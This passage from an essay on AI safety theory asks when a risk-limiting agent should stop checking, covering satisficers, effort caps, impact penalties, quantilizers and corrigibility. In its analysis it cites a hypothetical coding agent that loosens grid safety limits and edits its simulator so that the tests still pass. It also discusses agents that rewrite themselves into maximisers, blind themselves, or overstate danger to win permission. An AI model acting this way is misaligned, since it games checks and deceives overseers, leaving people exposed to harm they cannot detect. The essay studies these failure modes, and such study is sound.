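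Lipman proved that a list of options can be complete, meaning that it includes every available way to settle the doubts about everything on it. Adding levels of options one after another without end is generally not enough, because a plan that uses one calculation from every level belongs to none of them. Lipman therefore continued the construction beyond the first infinity, using the transfinite numbers of set theory, and showed that it eventually produces a complete list. The chooser then takes whichever option on it looks best.

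The economist building the model goes through all these levels, but stopping is one of the chooser's options, and a chooser who thinks it best can stop without first justifying that decision at every level.

This removes an objection to stopping, but doesn't show that an agent will stop. Lipman's list can include procedures that never stop calculating, and an agent that valued assurance above everything might prefer one of them. The proof also takes the agent's impressions as given, however mistaken they are, and doesn't show how to construct the list. Lipman adds that no procedure can resolve uncertainty about itself, and Ord and colleagues similarly said that an argument cannot fully allow for its own failure.

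Some AI systems already check more than is useful. Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) examined five of them and found that 41–52% of their reasoning text came after they had reached their final answer. Much of it repeated or rechecked earlier work. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that reasoning models recheck intermediate results too often, with diminishing benefit.

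Extra reasoning can also introduce errors. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) describes "harmful overthinking", in which a model reaches the right answer and then reasons its way to a wrong one. Reducing overthinking that was only wasteful did not reduce the harmful kind.

These findings support stopping once an answer has settled, at least for problems with known answers. Researchers can count how often settled answers are right on a mathematics test, but they have no such record for estimates of a catastrophe's probability.

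### Counting the harm done by control

If control adds to the risk of catastrophe, as Ćirković suggested, an agent that counts the added risk has a reason to stop.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how. Let *s* be the amount of control, and let the total risk of catastrophe be

*R*(*s*) = 0.01 exp(−*s*) + 0.0001*s*.

The first term is the original danger, which starts at 1% and shrinks as control increases. The second is the danger from control itself, which grows by 100 in a million with each unit of control.

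| Control, *s* | Original danger, per million | Danger from control, per million | Total, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1,353 | 200 | 1,553 |
| 4.6 | 101 | 460 | 561 |
| 7 | 9 | 700 | 709 |
| 9.2 | 1 | 920 | 921 |
| 15 | 0.003 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

The total risk is lowest when a little more control would add as much risk as it removes. That happens when 0.01 exp(−*s*) = 0.0001, so *s* = ln 100 ≈ 4.6, and the total risk is about 560 in a million. No amount of control can meet a limit lower than this. But an agent that counts both terms and tries to get as close to such a limit as it can will stop at 4.6, whereas the agent in the earlier model, whose effort did no harm, would continue for ever.

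An agent that counts only the first term never sees more control as harmful. A maximiser of this kind keeps adding control, while a satisficer with a limit of one in a million stops adding control at about 9.2 and concludes that it has succeeded, although the total risk is over 900 times the limit.

The agent doesn't need an accurate estimate of the harm it might do. If it thought control was ten times safer than it is, it would stop at 6.9 and believe the total risk was 79 in a million. The true figure would be about 700 in a million, only a quarter above the minimum. The serious mistake is to leave the harm out, or to estimate it as so small that it hardly counts. To meet a limit of one in a million, control would have to be about 1,300 times safer than the model assumes.

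The agent also needs a standard for what counts as harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses as its first reference point how well things would go, by the designer's preferences, if nobody deployed the agent. Anything worse is harmful, but harm can be minor, as when a robot breaks a vase. The paper therefore adds a second reference point, the value of a world whose state has nothing to do with human preferences, and measures how far the agent moves things towards it.

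Suppose the world without the agent scores 100 and a world unrelated to human preferences scores 0. An agent that stopped every pandemic by permanently imprisoning everyone might score 20, and would have caused a catastrophe even if nobody died. This definition would count harm that a limit on extinction alone leaves out. But the scores depend on the designer's true preferences, which designers can't fully write down, so the definition is more useful for analysing an agent than for programming one.

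### Following a fixed procedure

Designers can also write the goal so that the search has a definite end. They could tell the agent to carry out a fixed list of inspections once, put the results into a set formula, and proceed if the calculated probability is below one in a million. The FDA's calculated limit on cancer risk worked in much the same way. The agent then stops searching whatever the result, as long as the designers also say what to do if the probability is too high.

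The drawback is that the procedure doesn't account for new dangers. Suppose it covers six ways in which a laboratory could release a pathogen, and puts the total risk at one in ten million. The agent then notices a seventh, and its own credence in a release rises to one in 100. The procedure still gives one in ten million, so the agent goes ahead.

The designers could make an exception for new dangers, but the agent would then have to decide how hard to look for them, and the search would start again. If people revise the list once a year instead, the agent's work still ends, but a danger that appears just after a revision will go uncounted for almost a year.

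A capable agent may also find ways to improve the number without improving safety. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that runs an electricity grid and gets credit for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit and equipment shuts down to prevent damage, so the agent loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. Both scores look good, but the grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

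A fixed procedure is therefore safer if someone other than the agent carries it out, with instruments the agent can't alter. This keeps the agent from tampering with the measurement, but it doesn't protect against dangers missing from the list.

### Capping effort and side effects

Arbital defines a task as a goal that an AI can achieve as fully as possible with limited effort and within a limited space and time. A cap on effort stops the search directly. The agent in the earlier model could never get its credence below two in a million, but with a cap of ten units of effort, it would stop at 2.5 in a million.

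But designers must choose the cap before they know how hard the problem is. A cap of five units would have left that agent with a risk of 69 in a million, while ten units would have removed almost all of the avoidable risk. Arbital adds that limiting the main goal is not enough if some part of the system still tries to do its own job "as far as possible", for instance by saving ever more memory. The cap must also cover any helpers the agent creates.

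Marklund and colleagues give a formal argument for limiting how hard an agent pursues its goal. Under their assumptions, a fixed score based only on outcomes is unsafe for a very capable agent to maximise unless the score contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. Describing a single safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes. The agent is unlikely to be able to reach any particular outcome, so its designers might have to describe millions or billions of safe ones.

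Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. Suppose the agent loses points for departing from simple behaviour that is harmless but useless. Then, under mild conditions, there is a score containing very little information, and a level of restraint, with which the agent does better than that behaviour. The proof doesn't show how to find that level. In practice, restraint mainly means keeping an AI system close to an earlier version or stopping its learning early, and they accept that both limit how useful the system can be.

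The theorem about information also assumes that knowing whether one outcome is good tells the agent nothing about others, or nothing about those outside its cluster. Real preferences have more structure than that, so the theorem gives a reason for caution but does not measure the danger.

A cap on effort doesn't prevent actions that take little effort but have large effects, such as releasing a computer virus. Designers can try to limit side effects instead. One method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for actions that greatly change its ability to achieve a range of other goals. Seizing a power station would greatly change that ability, even if the agent's only goal was to count paperclips. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this method by adjusting the strength of the penalty while the agent works, with formal guarantees about how often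 the agent breaks the rules.

Such penalties can reduce harm, but they can also make agents less helpful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested AI agents that received requests for favours, some of which were traps that could harm an absent team. A penalty for causing harm cut the share of trap favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also cut the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic reports of errors caused by earlier favours seemed to help agents find safer ways to grant favours, but nobody could learn to avoid extinction this way, because it would leave no survivors.

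It is unclear how well these measures would work for more powerful systems. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that measures of impact apply only to fairly simple settings, such as grid worlds (small simulated mazes). The measures require a view of the whole environment, which a real-world agent doesn't have.

More fundamentally, preventing a catastrophe is itself a large effect, so a penalty strong enough to stop an agent from closing 1,000 innocent laboratories might also stop it from closing the one making a deadly pathogen.

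### Would a satisficer stay a satisficer?

A satisficer might still need these limits, although it seems to need none of them once it has reached its target. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer able to rewrite its own program might turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser's expected score is at least as high as a satisficer's, so becoming one is a way to reach the target. It may be the simplest way if a good plan is hard to work out and the program is easy to rewrite.

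A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximiser. The satisficer, whose target is an expected 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and then 10 if it turns down the 9. A satisficer that won the toss would accept the 9, so its expected prize before the toss is 8.5. If it became a maximiser before the toss, it would hold out for 10, and its expected prize would be 9.

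One reply is that the agent could instead choose a complete plan in advance, such as "turn down 9 and take 10", and remain a satisficer. Armstrong answered that an agent that plans this way already behaves like a maximiser in many situations. It does when only the best plan reaches the target, but when several do, it can still choose a modest one.

Another reply is that an agent already at its target has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that it has no reason not to, because both courses are acceptable. This shows that a satisficer may become a maximiser, which is a weaker claim than the title's suggestion that it wants to. The rule for choosing between acceptable plans therefore matters a great deal. A rule that favours the least effort could lead the agent to rewrite itself quickly as a maximiser, while a rule that favours the least change to the world would count everything the rewritten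 agent went on to do.

Other commenters suggested capping the score itself, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. Armstrong called this a maximiser with a bounded score, and such an agent might count its paperclips over and over, like the one in Bostrom's example. A satisficer could also build a separate maximising machine to do the work and leave it running afterwards. To prevent that, the designers would have to forbid every way of doing it, which Armstrong thought very difficult.

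Requiring the agent to stay above its target for ever would not make it safe either. As a commenter on Armstrong's post points out, the agent could then blind itself or switch itself off so that no new evidence could lower its expected score. An agent that had to keep its credence in a catastrophe below one in a million might do the same.

Armstrong's objection is strongest when the target is out of reach, since the agent then has a positive reason to improve itself. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a simpler agent with the same difficulty. The agent repeatedly chooses between actions and gives each one a value:

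(its share of past trials) × (its average payoff − the target).

Suppose action A yields 0.6 on average, action B yields 0.4, and the agent has chosen A 80% of the time. With a target of 0.5, A scores 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and B scores 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.02, so the agent stays with A. With a target of 0.9, A scores −0.24 and B scores −0.10, so the agent switches to B. An action that yields less than the target scores lower the more often the agent chooses it, so the agent never settles and would go on choosing the inferior action about 37% of the time.

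Relaxing the risk limit to what experience shows is possible would end the search. But a limit that rises whenever the agent fails to meet it no longer constrains the risk. The Shuttle managers did something similar when they came to accept damaged seals as normal.

Satisficing can also apply to only some of an agent's goals. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to make a language model's answers as good as possible by one standard and at least acceptable by others. An agent designed this way could treat the risk limit as a condition and some useful job as its main goal. Once it had met the limit, further checking would only delay the job. But the agent would also have a reason to underestimate the risk, as companies and space agencies do.

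### Choosing from what people would do

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different kind of limited agent, the quantilizer. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by expected score. It then picks at random from the top part of the distribution, for example the top 10%.

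Suppose 90% of human inspectors would check a batch of paperclips once or twice, 9% would check it three times, and 1% would check it more than three times. If more checking always scores higher, a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% will check three times with 90% probability and more than three times with 10% probability. None of the inspectors would build a planet-sized paperclip counter, so the quantilizer won't either.

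The most thorough inspections become ten times as likely as they were among people, and no action's probability can rise by a larger factor. If the agent uses the top fraction *q* of the distribution, each action becomes at most 1/*q* times as likely, so the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the harm from copying people at random. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor's bound is 10 times for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%, and no method with the same bound achieves a higher score.

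For an agent that chooses from the top 1% of human decisions to keep its risk below one in a million per decision, an ordinary human decision must have less than a one-in-100-million chance of causing the catastrophe. By the rule of three, about 300 million such decisions without a catastrophe would show this with 95% confidence. People make that many decisions about everyday matters, but not about how to handle a new technology.

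The bound also covers only one decision at a time. If the harms from several decisions add up, the bound still holds for their total, but it can fail when harm depends on a combination of decisions. An agent that chooses from the top eighth of human actions in two decisions can make a harmful pair 64 times as likely as it is among people. If it chooses from the top tenth in ten decisions, the factor can reach ten billion. Designers can avoid this by having the agent choose the whole sequence at once, but they then need a distribution of entire human plans.

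Carey (2019) found in *When to use quantilization* that quantilization gives the best available guarantee if an action's hidden effects can only be harmful, as when designers forget to list some kinds of damage. If hidden effects can also be extremely good, people's actions may look safe on average only because large benefits cancel large harms. A quantilizer might keep the harms and lose the benefits, so the only safe course is to copy people exactly. Carey thought only experiments could settle whether important tasks meet the conditions for using quantilization.

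MIRI offers quantilizers as an answer to Armstrong. Handing a task to a maximiser may be an easy way to reach a target, but it is a bizarre thing for a person to do, so a quantilizer would rarely do it. This answer gets weaker as people hand more of their work to powerful AI systems, because such delegation becomes ordinary.

A quantilizer's drawback is that it can't do much better than people. The right response to an unprecedented danger may be something that nobody in the distribution would try. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects both satisficers and quantilizers on the grounds that they would restrict an AI system's planning in every task, including harmless ones, and that the safety benefit is unlikely to justify this. An AI company with competitors will probably reach the same conclusion, even if these methods work.

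### Handing the decision back

An agent could also do a set amount of work, report its estimate to a person, and wait. If its limit were one in a million and its estimate were still 2.5 in a million, the person could accept the risk, pay for more work, or cancel the project. Premise 2 would fail, because the agent's duty would be to report honestly rather than to confirm that it had met the limit.

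Waiting is dangerous in an emergency. If a pathogen is spreading and nobody answers, the agent either does nothing or needs a rule for acting alone, and that rule also needs a point at which the search for assurance stops.

The agent must also care more about leaving the decision to people than about reducing the risk. Otherwise it has a reason to exaggerate the danger to get permission for more control. Researchers call this quality corrigibility. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes it as preserving people's ability to intervene even when this conflicts with the agent's current objective. Researchers have not found a simple goal that produces it. The person who receives the report usually can't confirm that the risk is below the limit either, so someone still has to decide how much to rely on an unconfirmed number.
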